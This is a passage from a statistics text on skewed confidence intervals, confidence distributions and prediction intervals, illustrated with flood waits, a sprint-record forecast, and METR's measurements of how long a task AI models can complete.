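The exact 90% interval for the five floods runs from 5.5 to 25.4 years, so it extends 4.5 years below the estimate of 10 years and 15.4 years above it. Statisticians call a distribution skewed when one side is longer than the other. A forecaster who writes "10 years, plus or minus a margin" gives both sides the same length, so at least one is wrong.

### Where skew comes from

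The flood interval is lopsided because there are only five waits and because averages scatter more on rivers where floods are rarer. If the true average were 5.5 years, 4.5 below the estimate, five waits would average 10 years or more only 5% of the time. If it were 14.5 years, 4.5 above the estimate, they would average 10 years or less 26% of the time. The data are therefore much stronger evidence against the low value than against the high one. The imbalance shrinks as events accumulate and almost vanishes with 500 waits.

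Quantities that cannot be negative often have skewed distributions, because there is limited room below the estimate and no limit above it. The five bus runs from the first section gave a symmetric interval for the mean journey time, but they give a lopsided one for the standard deviation of single journey times. The estimate is 4.5 minutes, and its 90% interval runs from 2.9 to 10.6 minutes.

Ratios are skewed because those with a smaller numerator fall between 0 and 1, while the rest range from 1 to infinity. The estimated ratio of the two rivers' average waits is 2, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.0. The interval extends 1.3 below the estimate and 4 above it, but it is symmetric in multiplicative terms, since the limits are 2 divided by 3 and 2 multiplied by 3. The interval for the lidocaine trials that Hjort and Schweder reanalysed is nearly symmetric in the same sense, since the estimate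 of 1.73 is 1.70 times the lower limit and the upper limit is 1.75 times the estimate. Analysts therefore usually calculate a symmetric interval for the logarithm of a ratio and then convert the limits back.

Uncertainty about a probability near 0 or 1 is lopsided because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. If a flood gate fails to close in 1 of 20 tests, the estimated failure rate is 5%, and the exact 90% interval runs from 0.3% to 21.6%. The normal approximation gives 5% plus or minus 8 percentage points, so its interval runs from −3% to only 13%. The exact interval for the success rate is lopsided in the opposite direction, running from 78.4% to 99.7% around an estimate of 95%.

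Readers can tell that something is wrong when a symmetric interval has an impossible lower limit, but a misleading interval can also look reasonable. If the planner keeps the width of the exact flood interval but centres it on the estimate, the result is 10 ± 10 years, or 0 to 20. This range holds 89% of the confidence, so it looks like a fair 90% interval, but the missing 11% is all above the embankment's 20-year threshold.

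### The 2008 sprint record

The first section's forecast of a 100-metre race in 9.72 seconds or faster during 2008 is a more extreme case. The world record at the start of that year was Asafa Powell's 9.74, so Hjort and Schweder had to extrapolate.

Their data were the 195 races they could find from 2000 to 2007 with a time of 10.00 seconds or better, about 24.4 a year. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and record sprints, provides a model for how far such races beat the 10-second threshold. In its standard form, the share of them that beat it by more than w seconds is

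(1 − aw/σ)^(1/a)

where σ sets the size of a typical margin and a determines how quickly large margins die out. For 9.72 seconds, w is about 0.28. If the number of fast races in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the probability of at least one at 9.72 or better is

p = 1 − exp(−24.4 × (1 − aw/σ)^(1/a))

This turns a question about one year into a question about a parameter, because p depends only on a and σ once the yearly number of races is given. The likelihood recipe then gives a confidence curve for p, with a point estimate of 3.4% and a 90% interval from 0 to 18.9%.

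The estimate of 3.4% means that about one in 700 races at this standard would reach 9.72, while the upper limit of 18.9% means about one in 116. These two rates are hard to tell apart from the data, because even if the true share were one in 116, almost a fifth of samples of 195 races would contain no such time.

The lower limit is zero because a model in which no human can run 9.72 fits the data tolerably well, and under that model p is exactly zero. When a is positive, the formula implies a fastest possible time. The best time in the data was 9.74, so the fastest possible time could be slower than 9.72.

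No symmetric interval can express this. One with the same width, centred on 3.4%, would run from about −6% to 13%. One that did not go below zero could extend no higher than 6.8%, and would leave out everything from 6.8% to 18.9%. Using a logarithmic scale does not help either, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Hjort and Schweder prefer the likelihood method to the usual estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors because the problem is naturally skewed.

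### Several best guesses from the same five waits

The peak, median and mean coincided for the bus runs but differ for the floods. The confidence distribution for the average wait has its peak at 8.3 years, its median at 10.7 and its mean at 12.5. The ordinary estimate from the same data and model is 10 years.

A change of scale also affects each best guess differently. A hydrologist might prefer to work in floods per century, which is 100 divided by the average wait, or in the logarithm of the wait. The table shows the result of finding each best guess on one of these scales and converting it back to years.

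| Best guess | Found in years | Found on the log scale | Found in floods per century | Too high in this share of repeated samples (version found in years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (mode) | 8.3 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 29% |
| Ordinary estimate | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 44% |
| Median | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 50% |
| Mean | 12.5 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 63% |

Only the median and the ordinary estimate still describe the same river when we switch from average wait to floods per century. The median does because relabelling the axis moves no confidence from one side of it to the other. The ordinary estimate is the value that makes the observed waits most probable, and their probability is the same whether we describe the river as having a 10-year average wait or 10 floods per century.

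The peak moves because a density measures confidence per unit of the axis. Converting years to floods per century stretches some parts of the axis, which lowers the density there, and compresses others, which raises it. The mean moves because the average of the reciprocals of a set of numbers is generally not the reciprocal of the numbers' average. Two analysts who both report "the most likely value" could therefore publish 8.3 and 12.5 years from the same five floods without either making an arithmetic mistake.

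The mean is also sensitive to the far end of the tail. If the planner had seen only one wait, of 10 years, the confidence distribution would have a peak at 5 years and a median at 14.4 years, but its mean would be infinite. The mean is useful for taking a weighted average of costs that rise in proportion to the quantity, but it should then be calculated on the scale of the costs.

The median is the best choice for a general-purpose headline, because it is too high as often as it is too low and does not depend on the units. The ordinary estimate is a reasonable alternative. It is too low in 56% of repeated samples, but its overestimates are larger on average, so its errors in years average out to zero. The forecaster should state which of the two is reported.

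Intervals raise the same issue. The 90% interval from 5.5 to 25.4 years is equal-tailed, meaning that it leaves 5% of the confidence on each side. The shortest 90% interval runs from 4.1 to 21.0 years and is about three years narrower. But the shortest interval in floods per century, converted back to years, runs from 6.0 to 33.1. The equal-tailed interval is the same on both scales, which is a good reason to prefer it unless the values near the boundary matter most.

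### How long a task an AI can complete

AI forecasters have had to deal with lopsided intervals in a widely cited series of measurements by METR, a research nonprofit that estimates the "time horizon" of AI models. METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each one. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, measured in human working time. The AI is usually much faster.

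METR's first published horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The lower limit is 3 hours below the estimate, and the upper limit is more than 15 hours above it. A symmetric interval of the same width would be 4 hours 49 minutes plus or minus 9 hours 18 minutes, starting at about minus four and a half hours.

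Taking logarithms removes only part of the skew. The estimate is 2.7 times the lower limit, but the upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate. A forecaster who wrote "give or take a factor of three" would overstate the uncertainty below the estimate and understate it above.

The remaining skew comes from the small number of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%, while the upper limit fell from about 21 hours to about 12. The 21-hour figure comes from a slightly different run of the old analysis. The table compares this result with those for other models on the enlarged collection. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

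| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

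The intervals for the weaker models are close to symmetric on a log scale. Intervals become lopsided as the models' horizons approach the length of the longest tasks in the collection, none of which exceeds 30 hours. An AI that succeeds at many of the longest tasks cannot have a short horizon, but it has too few failures to set a clear upper limit. Much of the upper tail for Opus 4.6 therefore reflects a shortage of long tasks.

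By May 2026 METR had reached the limit of this method. That month, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its results, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relies on a report in The Decoder, the estimate was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Giving a lower bound is sensible when the data constrain the upper end so weakly. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

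The log scale is itself a choice. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI models and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to linear in log time elsewhere. It therefore rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of GPT-4's interval lies in the flat region, so an interval that looks balanced in log time would look quite different on a scale of difficulty. Percentiles don't depend on the choice of scale, because a 95% limit in minutes is still a 95% limit after conversion to any increasing scale.

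### What the three numbers leave out

Suppose a manager wants to know how confident to be that Opus 4.5's horizon exceeds eight hours, a full working day. The first published figures were 1 hour 49 minutes, 4 hours 49 minutes and 20 hours 25 minutes. Even assuming the middle figure is the median, the answer could be anywhere from 2.5% to 50%. Fitting half a bell curve to each side of the median on a log scale gives about 25%, while spreading the confidence evenly between adjacent figures on the same scale gives 33%.

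The middle figure may not be the median, because it comes from the fitted curve, while the limits come from a bootstrap that resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. The three numbers are also not enough to work out the 80% interval, the mean or whether the distribution has two peaks. METR publishes its data and code, so readers can rerun the bootstrap and see the whole distribution. They would still need to check it, since bootstrap percentiles can put the long tail on the wrong side, as they did for the floods.

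METR notes that the errors for different models are correlated because all the models face the same tasks, so a comparison between two models is somewhat more precise than one would infer from their separate intervals. To show that precision, the analyst would need a confidence distribution for the ratio of the two horizons, because a full curve for each model would not account for the correlation.

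METR has also examined uncertainty that its intervals do not include. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made recent models' curves too flat and so raised their 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. The researcher who described it then tested other defensible choices, mostly on Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes at the time.

The shape of the success curve had a surprisingly large effect on the estimated horizons. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When the researcher replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. For recent models, reasonable alternative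 curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, by up to 100%.

The estimate also depended on the choice of tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, whereas most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's researcher took the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

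The human times are also uncertain. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the guesses METR used when it had to estimate a time fall within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. A rough correction for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, and also removing the public tasks lowered it to 5 hours 20 minutes, right at the bottom of the published interval. METR's researcher warned against relying on the exact numbers and thought the mix of tasks, which the interval does include, was still the largest source of uncertainty.

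Most of these adjustments lower the horizon estimates, even though the published interval has its long tail on the upper side. But some corrections raise them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking account of people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a failed attempt suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times indicate. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

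A confidence distribution built from METR's bootstrap alone would share these omissions, and its smooth shape might make it look more complete than it is. A better approach would be to draw one curve for each defensible analysis on the same axes, so readers could see how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of method and how much from the limited number of tasks.

### When an asymmetric interval is enough

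Readers don't need a whole curve to see skew, because an estimate of 10 with limits of 5.5 and 25.4 already shows it. For smooth distributions with one peak, the median and two limits can also be enough to estimate other probabilities. In the flood example, a shifted lognormal (a standard skewed curve) fitted through the median estimate and the two 90% limits gives 11% confidence that the average wait exceeds 20 years, the same as the exact answer.

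This works because the flood distribution has an ordinary shape and the middle number is the median. The sprint forecast's distribution does not have an ordinary shape. Its 90% interval reaches zero, so at least 5% of the confidence lies at zero or very close to it, but the share could be 6% or 30%. Those two shares would reflect rather different beliefs about whether a human can run 9.72 seconds at all. Readers can find the share from the height at which the confidence curve meets the left edge. If that height were 0.60, 20% of the confidence would be at zero.

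The cumulative curve also saves readers from having to fit a distribution to an interval themselves. Few would fit a shifted lognormal, and those who try may choose different shapes and get different probabilities, as with the 25% and 33% for Opus 4.5. With the curve, they can look up the probability for their own threshold, whether it is 8 hours or 20 years.

Where there is no room for a chart, a short row of labelled percentiles keeps most of the information. For the floods it would be:

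| 2.5% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 30.8 |

Even three numbers are more useful when each is labelled with its percentile. In January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year, and gave 15 hours as her 20th percentile, 24 as her median and 40 as her 80th. This was a personal judgement and not a confidence distribution, but readers could see that she put half of her probability above 24 hours and a fifth above 40. Readers cannot tell from METR's estimate and limits for Opus 4.5 how much of the distribution lies above the estimate.

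## From an estimated quantity to a future outcome

The confidence distribution for the five floods describes the river's long-run average wait between floods. A planner who asks when the next flood will come is asking about a single wait, and single waits vary widely even when the average is known. Forecasters often confuse the average wait with the next wait, and confuse both with the probability that a flood comes within some period.

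### Three targets

The long-run average wait, θ, is a fixed but unknown parameter that enough data would reveal. Under the exponential model, the probability of a flood within five years is 1 − exp(−5/θ), so it too is fixed and unknown. The next wait is a future outcome, and even a planner who knew θ exactly would be unsure how long it will be.

A distribution for θ, or for the five-year probability, therefore includes only the uncertainty from having limited data. A distribution for the next wait, called a predictive distribution, also includes the chance variation between waits. A prediction interval is a range meant to capture a future outcome in a stated share of repeated uses. The table gives 90% intervals for all three targets, calculated from the five waits and from 500 waits with the same 10-year average.

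| Target | From 5 waits | From 500 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average wait | 5.5 to 25.4 years | 9.3 to 10.8 years |
| Probability of a flood within five years | 0.18 to 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.42 |
| Next wait | 0.5 to 41.0 years | 0.5 to 30.0 years |

With a hundred times as much data, the intervals for the average and the probability shrink to a small fraction of their width, while the interval for the next wait narrows by only about a quarter. Even with five waits, chance variation accounts for about four-fifths of the predictive distribution's variance, and uncertainty about θ accounts for the other fifth.

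Over repeated samples, intervals calculated in the same way as "5.5 to 25.4 years, with 90% confidence" contain the next wait only 47% of the time. Readers can easily mistake the 90% for the chance that the next wait will fall within the interval.

The bus route shows the same difference. The 90% interval for its mean journey time is 45.7 to 54.3 minutes, but the 90% prediction interval for the next run is 39.6 to 60.4 minutes. *Prediction and asymptotics* (Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox, 1996) gives the formula for normal data, which multiplies the variance of a single observation by 1 + 1/n. The 1 accounts for the scatter of the new observation, and the 1/n accounts for the error in the sample average.

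### The next wait from a pivot

An exact forecast requires a pivot that contains the outcome instead of the parameter. For exponential waits, Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox use the next wait divided by the average of the past ones. Both are proportional to θ, so θ cancels, and the ratio follows an F distribution with 2 and 2n degrees of freedom for any river.

In this case the distribution is simple enough to derive by hand. Measure every wait in multiples of θ, and let S be the total of the five past waits. If S equals s, the probability that the next wait is longer than r times s is exp(−rs). To allow for the randomness of S, we need the average of exp(−rS) over all samples. S is the sum of five independent waits, so exp(−rS) is the product of five independent factors, and each factor averages 1/(1 + r). The average of the product is therefore (1 + r)^−5, which does not involve θ. The five observed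 waits add up to 50 years, so a next wait of y years corresponds to r = y/50, and

P(next wait ≤ y) = 1 − (1 + y/50)^−5

In *Prior-free probabilistic prediction of future observations*, Martin and Lingham (2018) reach the same formula for the next arrival in a stream of random events. They solve for the unknown rate in terms of the data and a random quantity with a known distribution, then substitute the solution into the model for the next arrival.

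Setting the formula equal to 0.90 gives an upper bound of 29.2 years. The 90% refers to repeated draws of six waits, in which the planner uses the first five to predict the sixth. The probability that the next wait on this river will be under 29.2 years depends on the true average, and is 95% if that average is 10 years but only 77% if it is 20. Tian, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the Number of Future Events*, call this probability, given the data in hand, the conditional coverage. They call its average over all possible datasets the unconditional coverage. Planners cannot calculate the conditional coverage without knowing the true average, so statisticians usually judge prediction methods by the unconditional coverage.

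### The same forecast by averaging

The confidence distribution leads to the same formula. For any given θ, the probability of a wait longer than y years is exp(−y/θ), and we can average this probability over θ, weighting by the confidence distribution. Under that distribution, 100/θ is a chi-square variable with 10 degrees of freedom, so 50/θ has the same distribution as S, the total of five waits measured in multiples of θ. Since y/θ is y/50 times 50/θ, we are again averaging exp(−rS), with r = y/50, and the result is (1 + y/50)^−5.

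On a computer the averaging takes three steps:

1. Draw a chi-square variable with 10 degrees of freedom and divide 100 by it to get a value of θ.
2. Draw a wait from the exponential distribution with that average.
3. Repeat many times and read off the percentiles of the simulated waits.

The first step seems to treat θ as random, although the river has only one true average. A Bayesian would justify this by interpreting the weights as degrees of belief. A frequentist can treat the weights as a calculation device and justify the resulting bounds by their correct coverage, which can be proved here using the pivot. Where no pivot exists, the coverage needs a separate argument.

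### What the plug-in forecast leaves out

A plug-in forecast treats the point estimate as the true parameter. For the floods, it uses an exponential distribution with an average of 10 years. The last column of the table gives the share of repeated samples in which the next wait falls below the plug-in bound.

| Stated level | Plug-in bound (years) | Predictive bound (years) | Actual coverage of the plug-in bound |
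|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9 | 7.4 | 48% |
| 90% | 23.0 | 29.2 | 85% |
| 95% | 30.0 | 41.0 | 90% |
| 99% | 46.1 | 75.6 | 96% |

The two forecasts nearly agree in the middle and differ most in the tail. The chance of more than 50 years without a flood is about 1 in 148 under the plug-in forecast and 1 in 32 under the predictive distribution.

A sample average that is too low reduces the plug-in bound's coverage more than one that is too high by the same amount increases it, so the errors do not cancel out. Suppose the true average is 10 years. If the five waits happen to average 5 years, the 90% plug-in bound is 11.5 years, and the next wait stays below it only 68% of the time, 22 percentage points short of the target. If they average 15 years, the bound is 34.5 years, and the next wait stays below it 97% of the time, only 7 points above the target.

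The 90% plug-in bound falls 2.6 percentage points short of its stated coverage with 10 waits and 1.3 points short with 20. This fits the general result in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2021) that the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n in well-behaved problems. With a few hundred waits, a planner could use the plug-in forecast without much harm.

### A flood within five years

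The plug-in probability of a flood within five years is 0.39, and the predictive probability is 0.38. They are close because five years is well inside the range of ordinary waits. Substituting the limits for θ gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.60 for the same probability.

The interval from 0.18 to 0.60 describes what the planner knows about a fixed property of the river, the share of five-year periods that contain a flood. The 0.38 is a forecast of one event. It is the average of the possible probabilities over the confidence distribution, so it already includes the uncertainty about θ. Widening it again to allow for the small sample would count that uncertainty twice.

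One probability is enough when a decision depends only on whether this one event happens. If an insurer must pay £1 million if there is a flood within five years, the expected payment is about £380,000. The expected payment and the risk of having to pay would be the same if the insurer knew that the probability was exactly 0.38, so the interval adds nothing to this calculation.

Uncertainty in the estimate does matter if more data may arrive before the decision. Compare this river with another that has 500 recorded waits, also averaging 10 years. The predictive probabilities are almost the same, 0.38 and 0.39. Suppose the next wait on each river is 40 years. The forecast for the next five-year period then drops to 0.28 on the first river and stays at 0.39 on the second. A planner who had seen both intervals would have expected this, and might have delayed an expensive decision about the first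 river.

The interval, or better the whole confidence distribution, is also needed when a rule refers to the probability itself. Suppose a building code bans new homes where the chance of a flood within five years is above 0.5. An official can't tell from the predictive probability of 0.38 how confident to be that the ban applies to the site, but the confidence distribution gives 18% confidence that the true probability exceeds 0.5.

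A report that gives both figures should label them separately, for example "38% chance of a flood in the next five years; the long-run rate behind this figure could plausibly be between 18% and 60%".

The exact guarantee applies to bounds calculated from the data, such as the 29.2 years, but not to the probability of an event by a fixed deadline. On a river where the true average wait between floods is 10 years, the chance of a flood within five years is 0.39. Over repeated samples of five waits, the predictive probability averages 0.42 and the plug-in probability 0.44, so both are too high, though the predictive probability is closer.

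### General methods and what they guarantee

Lawless and Fredette (2005), in *Frequentist prediction intervals and predictive distributions*, turned the pivot argument into a general method. If a pivot increases with the outcome, the predictive distribution at each candidate outcome is the pivot's cumulative distribution function, evaluated at the pivot's value for that outcome and the observed data. They define predictive distributions as confidence distributions with the future outcome in place of the parameter, so the percentiles give valid prediction intervals at every level.

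Lawless and Fredette also proved that such predictive distributions beat plug-in forecasts under certain conditions, and are the best available in some models with enough symmetry. They measured performance by average Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected loss in log probability density at the actual outcome compared with a forecaster who knows the true parameter. With five exponential waiting times, this loss is 0.147 for the plug-in forecast and 0.097 for the predictive distribution, about a third less.

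When no exact pivot exists, an analyst can correct the plug-in forecast by simulation. Tian, Nordman and Meeker describe a method that Rudolf Beran proposed in 1990. For the floods, a computer would draw five waits and a sixth from the exponential distribution with an average of 10 years, fit the model to the five, and record the fitted model's probability of a wait no longer than the sixth. After many repetitions, 90% of the recorded probabilities are below 0.946. The analyst therefore uses the 94.6% plug-in bound as the 90% bound, which gives 29.2 years. The result is exact here because the ratio of the sixth wait to the average of the other five is a pivot. In other regular problems, the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n², much faster than the plug-in forecast's.

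In 2018, Jieli Shen, Regina Liu and Min-ge Xie published a general framework for prediction that averages a model over a confidence distribution for its parameters. Shen's 2017 dissertation, *Advances in confidence distribution*, presents this approach as common ground for Bayesian, fiducial and frequentist prediction, since each averages a model over some distribution for its parameters. According to Tian, Nordman and Meeker, the theory guarantees correct coverage in large samples when the model has a single unknown parameter. The exact result for the floods is stronger than this guarantee.

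The distribution used for the averaging has to be a good confidence distribution. Averaging over simulated estimates instead, as in the percentile bootstrap, gives a 90% bound of 23.8 years for the floods. This is hardly better than the plug-in bound of 23.0, because the simulated averages have their long tail on the wrong side. Tian, Nordman and Meeker found the same in simulations with other distributions and advise against the method, since it takes more computing than the plug-in forecast without improving on it. Methods based on predictive likelihood rank candidate outcomes by a likelihood-like score. Hall, Peng and Tajvidi showed in *On prediction intervals based on predictive likelihood or bootstrap methods* (1999) that the coverage error of these methods also shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

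### Forecasting a count

Plug-in forecasts of counts can understate uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster uses the number of events in one century to predict the number in the next, and treats the observed rate as exact. The forecast allows for random variation in the coming century but ignores the equally large variation in the past one. When the counts are large, a stated 90% interval contains the actual number only about 76% of the time, and higher counts do not improve this. The plug-in method is safe only when the forecast period is short compared with the record.

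Manufacturers have the same difficulty when they forecast warranty claims. Tian, Meng and colleagues describe a case in which 80 of 10,000 units in service failed in the first 48 months, and management wanted a prediction interval for the number of further failures over the next 12 months. With ten times as many units, the manufacturer would know the failure rate more precisely but would also have more failures to predict. The researchers proved that the coverage of a plug-in bound in such problems does not approach its stated level as the number of units grows. Calibrating the bound by simulation corrects this in large samples.

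Martin and Lingham give an example with a known outcome. Over two years, 23 of 23,061 newborn babies had permanent hearing loss, and the task was to predict the number among 12,694 births the following year. Their 90% interval ran from 6 to 21, and the actual number was 20. Treating the observed rate as exact gives an interval from 7 to 19, which just misses the actual number. A single case proves little, but their interval is wider because it includes the uncertainty in the rate, which is substantial with a count of only 23.

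### Ranking a new value among old ones

All these forecasts rely on a model such as the exponential. A planner who doubts the model can use the ranks of the waits instead. If the five observed waits and the next one come independently from the same continuous distribution, the next wait is equally likely to have any rank from shortest to longest. It therefore has a 1-in-6 chance of falling in each of six intervals: below 2 years, between 2 and 5, between 5 and 8, between 8 and 13, between 13 and 22, and above 22. As with the other forecasts, these chances refer to repeated draws of all six waits.

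This argument has an old and disputed history. Vovk (2020), in *Conformal predictive distributions*, traces it to Harold Jeffreys, who argued in 1932 that a third observation has a one-third chance of lying between the first two. Fisher rejected this. Arthur Dempster and Bruce Hill later extended it to any number of observations. In cumulative form,

Q(y) = (number of past values below y + τ)/(n + 1)

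where τ is a random number between 0 and 1, which smooths out the jumps so that Q is exactly uniform at the actual outcome. Without it, the predictive distribution is known only to within 1/(n + 1) at each point between the observed values.

The method puts the chance of a flood within five years at 2 in 6, or 0.33, not far from the exponential model's 0.38. It is much less informative about long waits. The longest observed wait, 22 years, is an 83% upper bound for the next one. A finite 90% bound would require at least nine observed waits instead of five, and a 99% bound would require at least 99. The range from 2 to 22 years is a 67% prediction interval for the next wait, but a 93.75% confidence interval for the median wait.

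Conformal prediction extends ranking to forecasts that use other information. Suppose an engineer predicts each spring's highest river level from the winter snowfall. In the simplest version, the engineer fits a formula to some of the past years and uses it to predict the level in 19 others. The error for each year is the actual level minus the predicted level. If the years are interchangeable, next spring's error is equally likely to take any rank among the 20 errors. Adding the largest of the 19 past errors to next spring's prediction therefore gives a 95% upper bound. Adding each of the 19 errors in turn gives a whole predictive distribution. This distribution rises in steps, so it has no density. *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (2026) addresses this problem.

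Setting aside 19 years leaves fewer for fitting the formula. The full version of the method uses every year both to fit the formula and to rank the errors. It adds each possible level for next spring to the data in turn, refits the formula and ranks the errors again. This takes more computing, and the ranks form a proper distribution only if they never fall as the candidate level rises. Vovk notes that ordinary least-squares errors can violate this condition in extreme cases, but a standard rescaling of the errors always satisfies it.

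The coverage guarantee holds even if the formula is wrong. Xie and Zheng (2020) explain why in *Homeostasis phenomenon in predictive inference when using a wrong learning model*. If a bad formula predicts levels that are too low, the past errors are too high by a similar amount, and adding them back cancels the bias. The interval is wider, however, because the errors of a bad formula are more scattered.

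The cancellation depends on the new case being a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Xie and Zheng give the example of a model trained on a hospital's general patients and then used for a patient whose symptoms are unusually severe. The model's bias for that patient may be quite different from its bias for the average patient, so the stated coverage usually fails. An accurate model can still give a reasonable forecast for such a patient. The ranking guarantee is therefore a poor reason to neglect the model's accuracy, particularly because forecasters are often asked about unusual cases.

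### Time series

Ranking fails for a quantity with a trend. If a figure has risen every year for five years, the method gives only a 1-in-6 chance that next year's will be the highest yet. A forecaster can fit a trend and rank the deviations from it, but this works only if the deviations are interchangeable. Often they are not, because years above the trend tend to follow other years above it.

The model-based methods also become harder to use. Take a simple series in which each value is pulled back towards a long-run mean μ:

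next value = μ + ρ × (last value − μ) + random error

The last value now both helps to estimate the parameters and serves as the starting point for the forecast. Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox show that an exact pivot still exists when μ is the only unknown and the errors are normal. If ρ is close to 1, uncertainty about μ hardly matters, because the forecast is little more than the last value plus or minus the random error. But when ρ is unknown, as it nearly always is in practice, they have no exact solution and offer an approximation.

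Simulation must also preserve the dependence between observations. Shuffling them would destroy it, so analysts must simulate whole series from a fitted model or resample long blocks of consecutive values. Tian, Nordman and Meeker report that calibration reduces the coverage error for several kinds of series with normal errors. For more complicated dependence, it is not generally clear when the plug-in forecast is correct, even with unlimited data. Shen applied the confidence-distribution approach to a dependent series, the volume of applications arriving at a government agency, so such forecasts are feasible, but general guarantees for them are still scarce.

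For the floods, both the exponential model and the ranks assume that the river has not changed. If building upstream has made floods more frequent, the older waits are too long to represent current ones, and neither the 29.2-year bound nor the six equal chances can be trusted.

### Several parameters and several outcomes

The bus forecast had two unknowns, the mean and the scatter, but its prediction interval was still exact because Student's ratio removes both. Exact prediction intervals also exist for a large family of models, including the lognormal and the Weibull, which engineers use for lifetimes. Outside that family, statisticians have not agreed on how to define a confidence distribution for several parameters jointly, and Tian, Nordman and Meeker say that the theory of predicting from such a distribution needs further development.

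In practice, these methods often perform better than the theory guarantees. Martin and Lingham used 15 soil samples from outside a closed plating works to predict the average lead concentration in five samples from inside it, assuming lognormal concentrations with two unknown parameters. An average of lognormal values has no exact pivot, so the theory guaranteed their method's coverage only in large samples. The method gave a 95% upper bound of 136 mg/kg, compared with 139 and 152 from two earlier methods. The actual average was 83.6, so the site was not clearly more contaminated than its surroundings. They also simulated 90 combinations of sample size and parameter values, including samples of only five, and coverage matched the stated 90% to within simulation error.

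A planner who forecasts several outcomes from the same data cannot simply multiply their predictive probabilities. The chance that the next wait exceeds 10 years is 0.40, but the chance that the next two both do is (1 + 20/50)^−5, or 0.19, rather than the 0.16 given by squaring 0.40. Both waits depend on the same unknown average, so if the first is long, the second is more likely to be long too. Multiplying therefore underestimates the chance of a run of long waits, and also that of a run of short ones.

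A prediction region for two waits can also have any shape, such as a square or a triangle, and the data do not determine which is best. Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox suggest forecasting single quantities instead where possible. A planner worried about repair costs could forecast the total of the next two waits, and one worried about two floods in quick succession could forecast the shorter of the two waits.

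## Checking that the stated confidence is right

If the waits are exponential, the exact flood interval can be proved to have 90% coverage. Most methods have no such proof, so analysts check them in two ways. They simulate data with known true values to see whether the method works when its model is correct, and they compare past forecasts with outcomes to see whether the model fits real data.

### Simulating from a known truth

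Uniformity at the true parameter value is easy to check in a simulation, because the analyst chooses the truth. For the floods, this takes four steps:

1. Choose a true average wait, such as 10 years.
2. Draw five waits from the exponential distribution with that average.
3. Build the confidence distribution from those five waits alone, and record its height at 10.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and compare the recorded heights with a uniform distribution.

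The exact method gives a height of 0.73 if the first simulated sample averages 7 years, and 0.17 if the second averages 14 years.

In *Singhing with Confidence*, Wimbush, Gray and Ferson (2021) plot these heights in a graph they call a Singh plot, after the statistician Kesar Singh. The horizontal axis shows a stated confidence level, and the vertical axis shows the share of samples in which the height at the true value was at or below that level. This share is the actual coverage of the upper limit at that level, so a valid confidence distribution follows the diagonal.

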